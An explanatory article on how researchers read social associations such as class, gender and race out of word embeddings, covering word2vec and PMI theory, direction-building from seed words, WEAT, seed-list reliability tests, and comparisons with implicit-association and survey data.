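# Reading Social and Cultural Structure out of Learned Embeddings

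## What is an embedding, and why would social meaning appear in one?

An embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that a computer model learns for a word or a longer piece of text. Words or texts that people use in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The numbers can serve as coordinates, so each word or text has a position in a space. A vector of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper. Embeddings usually have a few hundred numbers per word, so nobody can draw the space, but we can still measure distances and angles in it.

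In the 2010s, researchers found that some lines through this space match social distinctions. On a line from *rich* to *poor*, *banker* and *lawyer* lie toward the rich end, while *nanny* and *carpenter* lie toward the poor end. *Scientist* falls on the masculine side of a line between masculine and feminine. The models learned these associations from text alone, without separate data on wages or gender. Social scientists saw a way to measure which concepts a society associates with each other, even for societies with no living members. It is still unclear whether these lines show that a model's learned representation of society corresponds to human concepts in general, or only that it contains the concepts researchers already knew to look for.

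### How word2vec learns

Much of the early work used word2vec, a program from Google. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes two versions of it. One predicts a missing word from the words around it (four before and four after worked best). The other, called skip-gram, takes a single word and predicts its neighbours. Neither needs labels or a dictionary, because the words to be predicted are already in the text.

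The sociologist Arseniev-Koehler (2021) explains the gap version in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*. Each word's vector may start as random numbers. The program averages the vectors of the words around the gap and picks the word whose vector is closest to that average. At first it is usually wrong, and after each wrong guess it adjusts the vectors slightly to make the right word more likely in that context. It then moves on to another gap. After many rounds, the researcher stops the training, ignores the predictions and keeps the vectors.

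Social meaning gets in through this repetition. The standard example comes from *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2019). Each time *banker* appears near words such as *affluent*, *moneyed* or *rich*, training moves its vector slightly toward the rich end of the space, and each time *nanny* appears near *needy*, *destitute* or *poor*, its vector moves the other way. If *doctor* and *lawyer* both appear near *office*, their vectors will move closer together even if no sentence in the corpus contains both words.

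Training adjusts a word's vector according to which words appear near it, with little sensitivity to what the sentence asserts. The version that predicts a missing word ignores the order of the surrounding words, so "the banker was never rich" pushes *banker* in much the same direction as "the banker was rich". The resulting vectors record which words writers put near each other, so they may be a good guide to stereotypes but a poor guide to facts.

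### Angles, directions and projections

Researchers usually compare two words by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and -1 when they point in opposite directions. People tend to rate word pairs with high cosine similarity as similar.

A direction is a line through the space whose two ends stand for opposites. The simplest way to get one is to subtract the vector for *poor* from the vector for *rich*, though researchers commonly average the differences from several such pairs. The words in these pairs are called seed words. A word's projection is a single number that measures how far its vector lies toward one end of the line. Kozlowski and colleagues first scale every vector to length 1, so the projection equals the cosine of the angle between the word and the direction.

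In their example, *golf*, *tennis* and *volleyball* project toward the rich end of an affluence direction, and *boxing* and *camping* toward the poor end. *Baseball* and *basketball* are nearly at a right angle to it, which indicates no strong class association either way. An analyst can also project the same words onto a gender direction, and so use one set of vectors to compare *opera* with *jazz* on both affluence and femininity.

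### Why subtraction carries meaning

People came to believe that the difference between two word vectors could be meaningful because of a piece of arithmetic. Subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding *woman* gives a vector whose nearest word is *queen*. Kozlowski and colleagues propose reading *woman* minus *man* as one step along a gender direction, so adding it to *king* moves the vector one step in that direction. In an embedding trained on Google News, they added *affluence* minus *poverty* to *hockey* and got *lacrosse*.

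Mikolov and colleagues built a test of 19,544 such questions. On a subset limited to common words, accuracy rose from 13.4% with 50 numbers per word and 24 million words of training text to 50.4% with 600 numbers per word and 783 million words of text. Later models trained on more text did better; Kozlowski and colleagues cite 74%. Two details of the test matter for studying social meaning. The search for an answer excludes the words in the question, so *queen* only has to be the nearest word other than *king*, *man* and *woman*. Only one of the fourteen question types is about gender, with pairs like *brother* and *sister*. Most of the others cover grammar or geography, and none covers class or race.

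The mathematical reason for the arithmetic starts from a table. Give every word a row and every possible neighbouring word a column. In each cell put the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Here P(w, c) is how often the two words occur together, and P(w) × P(c) is how often they would do so by chance. If *banker* and *rich* occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, the ratio is 8 and the score is its base-2 logarithm, 3. A pair that occurs together exactly as often as it would by chance scores 0.

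In 2014 Levy and Goldberg proved, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, that the usual form of skip-gram factorises this table without ever writing it down. That form trains on real word pairs and *k* randomly drawn pairs for each real one. In its best solution, multiplying a word's vector by a context's vector, number by number, and adding up the results gives PMI(w, c) − log *k*, so the vectors are a compressed copy of the table.

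Now suppose *she* is eight times as likely to appear near *queen* as near *king*, and eight times as likely to appear near *woman* as near *man*. In the *she* column, the base-2 logarithms then differ by 3 for both pairs. If the ratios match in every column, the *queen* row minus the *king* row equals the *woman* row minus the *man* row. Rearranging this gives the famous equation *king* − *man* + *woman* = *queen*.

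*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a model of why the ratios match. In the model, each word is a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute affects the word's contexts independently of the rest. The probability that two words occur together is then a product with one factor per attribute, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per attribute. *King* and *queen* differ only in gender, so subtracting one word's sum from the other's cancels every other term and leaves the same gender term that separates *man* from *woman*.

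When Korchinski and colleagues took co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia and deleted the cells joining the two words of each defining pair, such as *king* and *queen*, accuracy on the analogies hardly fell. Their model also accounts for this result. The gender difference is spread over the contexts of thousands of other words, so deleting the direct co-occurrences does not remove it. If the same is true of class and race, an embedding could contain a stereotype that is almost never explicit in its source text.

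Korchinski and colleagues call their model a great simplification, and mention complications such as words with several senses, like *bank*, and attributes that form hierarchies. The independence assumption seems especially likely to fail for social attributes. In novels, the words that appear near rich women need not be a combination of those that appear near the rich and those that appear near women.

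Levy and Goldberg's equality is exact only if the vectors have enough numbers to reproduce the whole table, and in practice they never do. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) showed that a close relative of word2vec learns the components of a similar table one at a time, strongest first, until the vectors can hold no more. Unlike PMI, the values in this table stay bounded when two words almost never appear together. With 200 numbers per word and two billion words of Wikipedia, word2vec itself answered 68.0% of the analogy questions correctly. Vectors computed directly from the similar table answered 66.3%, and those from a standard least-squares compression of the raw PMI table answered only 8.4%. The common remark that word2vec factorises PMI therefore describes its target correctly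 but is misleading about the vectors it learns.

### Word embeddings and hidden states

Word2vec gives each word a single fixed vector, as does GloVe, another popular method, which starts from an explicit table of word co-occurrence counts. The vector for *depression* therefore blends the illness with the economic slump, in proportions that depend on the training text. This average is convenient for a sociologist who wants one number per word, but it hides the differences between a word's senses.

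A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, also starts with a fixed vector for each word or word fragment, but then recomputes it at each layer using the surrounding text. The vector at any layer is called a hidden state, and it is specific to one use of the word in one passage. For example, *depression* gets different hidden states in a sentence about therapy and a sentence about the 1930s. Arseniev-Koehler cites a 2019 study by Kawin Ethayarajh, which found that in models from that period, one fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation among a word's context-dependent vectors, on average.

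Despite that figure, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that findings about word embeddings bear on language models. The months of the year form a circle both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. How often two months occur together in text depends on how far apart they fall in the year, and the paper derives the circle from this regularity. The circle survived in word embeddings of moderate size even after the team removed every sentence containing two months, because the time of year also affects how often many other words occur together. Simple co-occurrence therefore still shapes the representations inside much larger systems. The paper's examples are months, years and places, though, and a class system is much less regular than a calendar.

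### Why sociologists took an interest

Sociologists of culture had long wanted to measure meaning at scale. Close reading is slow and hard to reproduce, and teams that code texts by hand often disagree when the themes are subtle. Embeddings can cover millions of books, and they resemble a theory the field already had.

Structuralism, which goes back to the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, holds that words get their meaning from their relations to other words, and that the link between a word and a thing is arbitrary. Kozlowski and colleagues give the example of *posh*, which has meaning in an embedding only because it is near *wealth*, closer still to *style*, and far from *plain* and *cheap*. Each of those words also gets its meaning only from its position relative to the others.

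Arseniev-Koehler and Foster (2020), in *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning*, proposed word2vec as a plausible model of how people absorb culture from what they read. Their embeddings, trained on *New York Times* articles, linked obesity to women, immorality, poor health and low social class. They suggest that a reader of the same articles might pick up the same links without noticing.

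Arseniev-Koehler's later paper is more cautious about the theory but finds a good fit on several points. Embeddings learn each word from its relations to others, and a vector has no meaning outside its own space. They also assume that a coherent system lies beneath the messy ways people use words, since a few hundred shared dimensions must represent the whole vocabulary. Analysts generally study this system as a snapshot, as structuralists did with language. The directions that social scientists draw are binary oppositions, which structuralists considered basic to culture.

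Embeddings also share structuralism's old problems. Text alone misses meanings that people learn from their bodies and senses. A version of word2vec trained on sounds as well as text placed *apple* near *bite* and *chew*, while the ordinary version placed it near *pear* and *fruit*. Using one vector per word also makes meaning look more settled than it is, though hidden states partly remedy this. Embeddings also capture language as a snapshot, although word2vec can at least resume training on new text, whereas methods based on a table of counts must build the whole space at once. All these objections apply to the claim that a word's meaning consists in the words that appear around it. An analyst can avoid some of them by claiming only that the two are correlated.

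Her objection to binary oppositions matters most here. If researchers measure morality as a line from good to evil, any word that scores as more good must score as less evil, whatever the culture thinks, because the method imposes the opposition in advance. In the studies she reviews, gender measured this way matched human ratings especially closely and race did not. She suggests that gender may be an outlier in how far language treats it as two poles. Finding words arranged between two poles is therefore weak evidence that the culture, or the model, organises the matter that way.

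### Specified, unspecified and unnamed concepts

How researchers find a match between a model and a human concept affects what it shows about whether the model's picture of society matches human concepts in general. A specified concept is one the researcher named before looking. For example, Kozlowski and colleagues chose *rich* and *poor*, drew a line between them to represent affluence, and looked at where other words fell along it. Success shows that the space contains that distinction, but not what else it contains or how much.

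An unspecified concept is one that nobody named in advance but that people recognise when they see it. In a 2025 study of word2vec, for example, Karkada and colleagues computed the main axes along which the word vectors vary, without choosing any seed words, and listed the words nearest to each axis. Near the thirteenth were *britain*, *anglo*, *welsh*, *scottish* and *australian*, which most readers would recognise as a national grouping. But the list also included *produced*, *ltd* and *sold*, so a reader has to ignore some of the words to call the axis "Britain". Automatic tools such as sparse autoencoders search for unspecified concepts on a far larger scale. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a language model's hidden states as a few active features from a long learned list.

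An unnamed concept would be a regularity that the model uses but that people have no word or category for. Examples are hard to give. The words nearest to the hundredth axis in the same study include *il*, *northern*, *worker*, *laid*, *ireland* and *oak*. They might reflect a pattern in English prose that nobody has had reason to name, or they might equally be noise, which according to the study builds up as a model adds weaker components. A list of neighbouring words is not enough to tell which.

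## How do researchers build a direction for gender or class?

Researchers can build a direction for class by subtracting the vector for *poor* from the vector for *rich*, which removes much of what the two words share and leaves the contrast between them. The cosine similarity between *opera* and *rich* alone doesn't reliably show how strongly a body of text associates opera with wealth. Writers discuss riches and poverty in many of the same passages, so a word close to *rich* is usually close to *poor* as well. Stoltz, Taylor and Dudley (2024), in *A Tool Kit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis*, warn that even an average of several poverty words will probably lie near *wealth*.

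### From word pairs to a score

For *n* pairs of seed words, with *a* at one pole and *b* at the other, the averaged direction *d* and the score of any other word *w* (its cosine with *d*) are:

d = (1/n) × [(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) + … + (aₙ − bₙ)]

score(w) = (w · d) / (|w| × |d|)

The dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding the products, and the bars mean a vector's length. A positive score puts the word on the *a* side.

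An invented example with two numbers per word shows the arithmetic. Let *rich* be (0.8, 0.6), *poor* (0, 1), *opera* (0.6, 0.8) and *boxing* (0.28, 0.96), all of length 1. *Opera* has a cosine of 0.96 with *rich* and 0.80 with *poor*, so it is close to both. Subtracting *poor* from *rich* gives (0.8, −0.4), which has length 0.894. The dot product of *opera* with this difference is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16, and dividing by 0.894 gives about +0.18. The same steps give about −0.18 for *boxing*.

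A second pair, *affluent* (0.96, 0.28) and *destitute* (0.28, 0.96), has a difference of (0.68, −0.68). The average of the two differences is (0.74, −0.54).

| Direction | *opera* | *boxing* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *rich* − *poor* | +0.18 | −0.18 | 0.36 |
| *affluent* − *destitute* | −0.14 | −0.48 | 0.34 |
| Average of both | +0.01 | −0.34 | 0.35 |

With the first pair, an analyst would report that opera leans rich. The second pair alone would put it on the poor side, and the average shows almost no association. The gap between opera and boxing hardly changes, though the example gives *destitute* the same vector as *boxing*, so the second pair was bound to push *boxing* toward the poor side. A score of zero means only that a word is at a right angle to the direction built from these seed words, and other seed words would put the zero somewhere else. "Opera is more upper-class than boxing"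 is therefore a safer reading than "opera is upper-class".

Kozlowski and colleagues average many pairs for this reason. Their affluence direction includes *priceless* and *worthless* as well as *rich* and *poor*. Extra pairs seem to help only a little. In *Bad Seeds*, a study of how researchers choose seed words, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) describe the gain that Kozlowski's team found as small.

### Pairs, pools and principal components

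Some lists have no natural pairs. No first name is the opposite of *Emily*, for example. Stoltz and colleagues describe a "pooled" version for such cases, which averages all the words on each side and then subtracts one average from the other:

d = average of A − average of B

The two lists can differ in length. When they have the same length, pooling gives the same direction as averaging pair by pair, because the total does not depend on how the researcher pairs the words. Thinking in pairs may still help researchers choose good words.

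Pairing does matter in a method that Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced in 2016. They ran a principal component analysis on the differences within the pairs, which finds the line that accounts for the most variation among them. The analysis also shows how much variation is left over, so a researcher can see whether one line is enough.

Antoniak and Mimno tested this method on *New York Times* articles from the spring of 2016. With pairs such as *man* and *woman*, one component dominated. The words at its ends were mostly sensible, with *herself*, *ms* and *she* at one end and *his* and *himself* at the other, although *baseball* and *pitching* also appeared at the masculine end. When they shuffled the pairs, no component dominated. With Kozlowski's class pairs, however, the shuffled pairs produced a component that explained more variation than the one from the proper pairs. Grammar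 may be the reason. *Richest* minus *poorest* cancels the superlative, but *richest* minus *poor* leaves it in. A difference in grammatical form could easily be larger than a difference in class, so a component that explains a lot of variation does not necessarily represent class.

A single line also works poorly for some categories. For religion, Stoltz and colleagues suggest building separate directions for Christian, Muslim and Jewish vocabulary, each by subtracting the average of the other groups.

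### WEAT and the distance to group averages

Sometimes the question is about two groups of words. A researcher may want to know whether words for the arts are closer to female terms than words for the sciences are. Aylin Caliskan and colleagues devised the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, for such questions in 2017. It starts with a score for a single word *w* against two attribute lists, *A* and *B*:

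s(w, A, B) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

It then compares two target lists, *X* and *Y*:

WEAT = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

In the two-number example, *A* is *rich* and *affluent*, and *B* is *poor* and *destitute*. *Opera* has an average cosine of 0.880 with *A* and 0.868 with *B*, so its score is 0.012. *Boxing* scores −0.311. With *opera* as the only word in *X* and *boxing* as the only word in *Y*, WEAT is 0.32.

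The number 0.012 is *opera*'s dot product with the averaged direction, before dividing by that direction's length. When all the seed vectors have length 1, WEAT's score for a word is therefore equivalent to its score on the pooled direction, apart from that division. WEAT adds a statistical test, in which the researcher repeatedly reshuffles the target words into two random groups and checks how often they give a result as large as the real one. To compare results across studies, researchers usually report an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of all the target words' scores. As Antoniak and Mimno point out, the reshuffling only uses words already on the lists, so it cannot show whether other reasonable words would have given a different answer.

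The other common measure uses straight-line distance. The researcher averages the vectors of each group to get two points, *g*₁ and *g*₂, and then takes a list of words *W*, such as occupations:

D = average over the words w in W of ( |w − g₁| − |w − g₂| )

A negative result means the words are on average nearer to the first group. With the rich words as the first group and the poor words as the second, *opera* gets −0.04 and *boxing* +0.65. The signs are reversed because the measure uses distance, and the numbers are on a different scale from cosines. Nikhil Garg and colleagues used this measure in 2018 to track gender and ethnic stereotypes through a century of text. It suits that work because it reduces a list of occupations to one number per decade. A direction is more useful for placing many words on one scale or for comparing scales.

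### The angle between two directions

Researchers can also measure the angle between two directions in the same space. For example, the cosine between a direction for affluence and one for education shows how closely being rich and being educated are associated in the texts. Kozlowski and colleagues expect unrelated directions to be roughly at right angles, and read a departure from 90 degrees as a sign of a meaningful relationship. They built seven directions, for affluence, employment, status, education, cultivation, morality and gender, and compared them in each decade of the twentieth century.

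Right angles are a reasonable baseline because two random directions in 300 dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular, with a cosine within about 0.1 of zero. But the choice of seed words can itself create a relationship between directions. For example, *priceless* and *worthless* differ in praise as well as in price, so an affluence direction that includes them will probably lean toward any other direction with a good end and a bad end, such as morality. A small angle between affluence and morality could then reflect the seed list rather than a belief that the rich are virtuous. An analyst could check by rebuilding the affluence direction without such pairs and measuring the angle again.

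In the worked example, *rich* − *poor* and *affluent* − *destitute* are about 18 degrees apart, which is enough to change the sign of *opera*'s projection.

### How seed words go wrong

Dutch examples in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) show how a direction built from a single word pair can fail. *Hij* and *zij* mean "he" and "she", but *zij* also means "they", and the supposedly feminine end of that direction consists of words like "we", "their" and "jointly". *Haar* means "her" but also "hair", and the *haar* end of the direction from *hem* ("him") to *haar* has words like "of", "around" and "as well as". The direction from *man* to *vrouw* ("woman") mixes gender with the difference between slang and formal writing. Dutch speakers also use *man* as a casual form of address, so the masculine end is full of slang for fools and idlers, while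 the feminine end has abstract nouns such as "motherhood" and "pregnancy". Printing the words at each end makes all three faults obvious, and the paper recommends doing so before using a direction.

Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on bias. One list contained 1,460 words. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work, often without checking that the words suited the new texts. Some lists contained the stereotype they were supposed to measure. A list for ugliness included *fat* and *wrinkled*, and one for domestic work included *mom*. An "unpleasant" list included *cancer*, which could make a group look disliked if the texts often discuss that group's health.

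The choice of word list can change a study's conclusion. Antoniak and Mimno tested this with the hypothetical question of whether Goodreads book reviews portray women more negatively in romance or in history and biography. They measured how close several published "female" lists were to a set of unpleasant words. The lists gave roughly similar results for romance reviews but widely varying ones for history and biography, so some showed a clear difference between the genres and others showed none. One list consisted of words like *woman*, *she* and *her*. Another included *baker*, *nanny* and *socialite*, and using those words to represent women assumes a stereotype.

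They also measured how well a direction separates its own seed words. They ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction, took the average rank of each seed list, and scaled the difference between the two averages to run from 0 to 1. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia articles, career words and family words scored 0.933. Two published lists of black and white surnames scored 0.050, which is unsurprising because both include *harris* and *robinson*. Many black and white Americans share surnames, so a list of surnames from the census may not define a race direction at all.

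More generally, the more similar the two lists are, the worse the direction between them. Across randomly generated lists of nouns, the similarity of the two lists had a correlation of −0.67 with the share of variation that one line explained. Subtracting two nearly equal vectors leaves little except the quirks of the individual words. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the study from its written description, since the original code was not public, and confirmed most of it. They found the same downward trend in Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, but it was almost absent or slightly reversed in the Goodreads reviews. The link between similar lists and poor separation of the seed words appeared in all their datasets. Similarity between the lists is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but the correlation of −0.67 comes from one corpus.

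### Testing a seed list

In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) borrow three questions from psychological testing. They ask whether a score stays the same when the researcher retrains the embedding from different random starting numbers, whether different scoring formulas give consistent scores, and whether different words for the same concept give consistent scores. Most tools for checking seed lists address the third question.

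If several word pairs all capture wealth, their differences should point in roughly the same direction. Andrei Boutyline and Ethan Johnston created a score called PairDir to measure how parallel the differences are. In *Forging Better Axes* (2023), they found that it predicted a direction's accuracy better than the other reliability measures they compared. The documentation for text2map, an R package, applies PairDir to eight pairs that Kozlowski and colleagues used for a soft-to-hard direction. The average score was 0.169. *Soft* and *hard* scored highest at 0.297, while *delicate* and *dense* scored −0.004, which means their difference was not parallel to the others.

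An average cosine of 0.169 is low, since perfectly parallel differences would score 1. Averaging the differences helps because each contains a small shared part and a large part specific to its own two words. The shared parts add up, while the specific parts mostly cancel. If eight differences of equal length have an average cosine of 0.169 with one another, their average cosine with their mean is about 0.52.

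Boutyline and Johnston used the score to repair the list. They kept *dense*, tried each of about 100,000 words in place of *delicate*, and read through the 100 best candidates for one that made sense as its opposite. The reading is necessary because a word can score well without being an opposite. In text2map's demonstration, which drew 100 words at random, the best partner for *dense* was *vomitous*, at 0.057, followed by *doosras*, a term from cricket, and both scored better than *delicate*. Parallel differences show that the pairs measure something in common, but a person has to decide whether it is softness.

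PairDir needs two poles and, in its original form, matched pairs. In *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces*, Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues (2025; final version in *Sociological Methodology*, June 2026) proposed relco, a test of seed words that also works for a concept with only one pole. It generates a series of artificial documents. The first ones consist largely of seed words, and each later one replaces more of them with unrelated words. The researcher measures how similar each document is to the concept's vector and fits a line relating similarity to the share of seed words. The slope of the line is the score. A steep slope means the seed words represent the concept much better than the unrelated words do, and a flat one means they do no better. Taylor and colleagues checked the measure against dictionaries compiled by experts and by crowds,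 and against expert-labelled social media posts.

Relco and PairDir both score seed words using a vector or a set of differences made from those same words, so a list that consistently measures the wrong thing, such as formality instead of class, could pass either test. Testing the direction on words that weren't used to build it is a stronger check. Stoltz and colleagues did this for the five senses. They built a direction for each sense from four to six seed words, then tested it on 80 other words that people had rated as strongly linked to that sense. The share that landed in the top 30% of the vocabulary ranged from 84.5% for touch to 100% for hearing and smell, compared with 30% expected by chance. Class is harder to test this way because few dictionaries include ratings for it.

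Studies that cover several years need to check that the direction keeps its meaning. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text Using the Word Embedding Projection* (2026) distinguishes two checks. One compares each year's direction with one built from the whole period, and the other tests whether the seed words keep the same order along it. A direction can turn somewhat without changing the order of the words along it, and the order matters more for most comparisons between words.

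### Correcting a direction with human ratings

If people have already rated some words for the property in question, a researcher can use the ratings to adjust the direction itself. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, look for a direction *f* that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

α × (squared error in predicting the ratings) + (1 − α) × (1 − cosine of f with the seed direction)

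The first part pulls *f* toward the ratings, and the second keeps it near the direction *d* from the seed words. The number α sets the balance between the two, and low values worked well. In their best version, the researchers also added the seed words to the rated words and gave them ratings more extreme than any people had given.

They tested this on ratings of animals, clothes, professions and other categories for properties such as size, danger, wealth and gender. Accuracy was the share of word pairs that the direction ordered the same way the raters did, so guessing gives about 0.5. With GloVe vectors, seed words alone reached 0.64 and the combined method 0.80. The combined method did better in all 50 pairings of category and property. The gain averaged 27.3 percentage points in the fifth of cases where the seed words had done worst, and 1.7 points where they had done best.

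Accuracy barely improved for gender, rising from 0.85 to 0.86 for professions. It rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for the wealth that clothes suggest, and from 0.48, no better than guessing, to 0.76 for the cost of clothes. These figures support Arseniev-Koehler's suspicion that gender is unusually easy to capture with a line between two poles. A method that works for gender may therefore need much more checking before researchers trust it for class.

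Ratings alone did badly, at 0.54. Most categories had about 50 rated words and each vector had 300 numbers, so many directions would fit the ratings perfectly but fail on new words. To confirm this, Erk and Apidianaki scrambled the ratings and still found a perfect fit every time. The seed words narrow the choice. The method also did worse than seed words for formality in GloVe vectors, where accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.69. A follow-up, *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity* (2025), got better results on the object ratings by fitting the order of the words instead of their exact scores.

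The correction has a drawback for sociologists: once a class direction is adjusted to fit survey answers, its agreement with similar surveys is no longer independent evidence that the texts contain those associations. Erk and Apidianaki work with psychological data, where the goal is to predict what people say about size or danger, and they note that raters in social research may bring biases of their own. The method is also of limited use for older books, because readers from 1900, for example, can't be surveyed, and ratings from people today would pull the direction toward the present.

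## Do the readings match what people say they associate?

Researchers can check a direction built only from seed words by asking people about the same things. If *opera* scores higher than *boxing* on an affluence direction and most people also rank it higher, the reading has independent support. The first well-known comparison used reaction times, and later ones used ratings.

### Reaction times

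The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures how quickly people sort words when two categories share a response. People are much faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of association. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used WEAT to look for the same associations in GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web pages. They took their word lists from the psychological studies, which left them little room to pick words that suited the result. They chose eight IATs that covered general social attitudes and had existing word lists, and reproduced the results of all eight.

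| Association | People tested | IAT effect size | WEAT effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 32 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 32 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 26 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | about 39,000 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics with male words, arts with female words | about 28,000 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
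| Science with male words, arts with female words | 91 | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental illness temporary, physical illness permanent | 135 | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young people's names pleasant, old people's names unpleasant | about 43,000 | 1.42 | 1.21 |

WEAT only compares the two groups, so the result for names means that African American names leaned less toward the pleasant words than European American names did. They may still have been closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. Some of the African American names in the original IAT were too rare in the web text to use, so the team dropped them and an equal number of randomly chosen European American names, which left 32 of each.

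The two methods agree on the direction of each association but not on its strength. Career and family is the weakest association in the IAT column and the strongest in the WEAT column. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers directly, because an IAT effect size depends on variation among people and a WEAT effect size on variation among words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the paper, explains that an embedding gives something like the average association among everyone who wrote the text, with no way to see how much those people differ.

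Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, measured the mismatch. IAT and WEAT effect sizes correlated at only 0.26 across the four tests of pleasantness, where 1 would be a perfect match. The same calculation across all eight rows of the table gives −0.14. Neither figure means much with so few tests, so they turned to 95 IATs, with about 200,000 complete responses, on subjects ranging from gay and straight people to dogs and cats. WEAT accounted for 13% of the variation in the results, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.36.

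Bhatia and Walasek did better by training a model to predict people's ratings of how pleasant words are from the word vectors, then applying it to the concepts in each IAT. It accounted for 26% of the variation overall, 55% for IATs that used words and 12% for those that used pictures. The model wrongly predicted that people would favour Pepsi over Coke, which the researchers suspect is because *coke* is also a drug and a fuel.

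The model was worse at predicting what people said about their own attitudes. Of 11 self-report measures, it best predicted participants' beliefs about how their culture regards the two concepts, explaining 13% of the variation. This fits the idea that embeddings reflect shared associations more than personal opinions, although even that measure was only weakly related to the embedding.

Caliskan and colleagues also compared their vectors with behaviour and with official statistics. In an earlier experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview than those with African American names. The European American names were also closer to pleasant words in the embedding, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 for two lists of pleasant and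 unpleasant words. This result is consistent with employers having absorbed the association, but it does not show that the association caused their decisions.

The gender associations of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in those occupations in the United States in 2015. Stereotypes about gender and work therefore largely coincide with the facts, so a match between the embeddings and people's beliefs about jobs could come from either.

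### Ratings of class, gender and race

Kozlowski and colleagues set a harder test than WEAT by checking whether projections put many separate words in the same order as people do. In 2016 and 2017 they asked 398 Americans, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, to rate 59 items from 0 to 100. Respondents rated how working-class or upper-class an item such as steak is, and also rated items from feminine to masculine and from white to African American. The team picked occupations, foods, clothes, vehicles, music genres, sports and first names that were likely to differ widely on these scales. They then correlated the items' average ratings with their projections in three embeddings.

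| Source of the embedding | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books, 2000–2012 | .53 | .76 | .27 |
| Google News | .58 | .88 | .75 |
| Web pages | .57 | .90 | .44 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. For gender in web pages that is 81%, but for class it is at most about a third. The wording of the survey may explain part of the gap. Respondents placed items between working class and upper class, while the embedding direction ran from poor to rich. These scales can differ, since a plumber can earn a good living and still count as working-class.

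The survey and the Google News embedding matched fairly well on music genres, agreeing on the main contrasts. Both placed opera as upper-class and white, and jazz as upper-class and African American. Rap and hip hop leaned working-class, as did bluegrass, which leaned white. But correlation doesn't depend on where zero lies on either scale, so the test supports only comparisons between words.

To test the method on the past, the team used ratings published by psychologists in 1958, in which 30 college students rated 360 common words on 20 scales such as hard to soft. The team compared the ratings for 349 of those words with an embedding trained on books from the 1950s. All 20 correlations were positive and statistically significant, and six exceeded .60. This is the main evidence that a direction can recover the associations of people who can no longer be surveyed, and the team relied on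 it for their study of class across the twentieth century. However, 30 students are a narrow sample of 1950s America.

The six best scales included kind to cruel, good to bad, beautiful to ugly, and true to false, all of which have a good end and a bad end. Charles Osgood, who developed this kind of rating scale, had found that a general judgment of good or bad accounts for much of how people answer on many different scales. The embedding may therefore have done well on all four largely because it separates nice words from nasty ones.

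### Beliefs about kinds of people

The stereotypes that most concern sociologists are about people, not items such as steak and opera. In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) asked 247 respondents about 57 identities, such as *judge*, *thug* and *toddler*, on seventeen dimensions. Three were general impressions (good or bad, powerful or powerless, active or inactive). The others were age, gender, five racial and ethnic groups, and links to seven institutions, including family, medicine and politics.

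They compared these answers, and three earlier sets of ratings, with twelve embeddings, using many combinations of seed words and scoring formulas. The average correlation was 0.32. Choosing a small embedding could lower it by as much as 0.35, but the formula made little difference. The correlation varied most with the dimension being measured. Gender and the links to institutions matched well, while age and race matched badly.

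The choice of seed words had a limited effect on every dimension except gender. There, taking the words from the survey's own scale lowered the correlation by about 0.5 compared with a standard list based on words like *he* and *she*. There was no obvious reason to expect this drop from the survey's wording alone.

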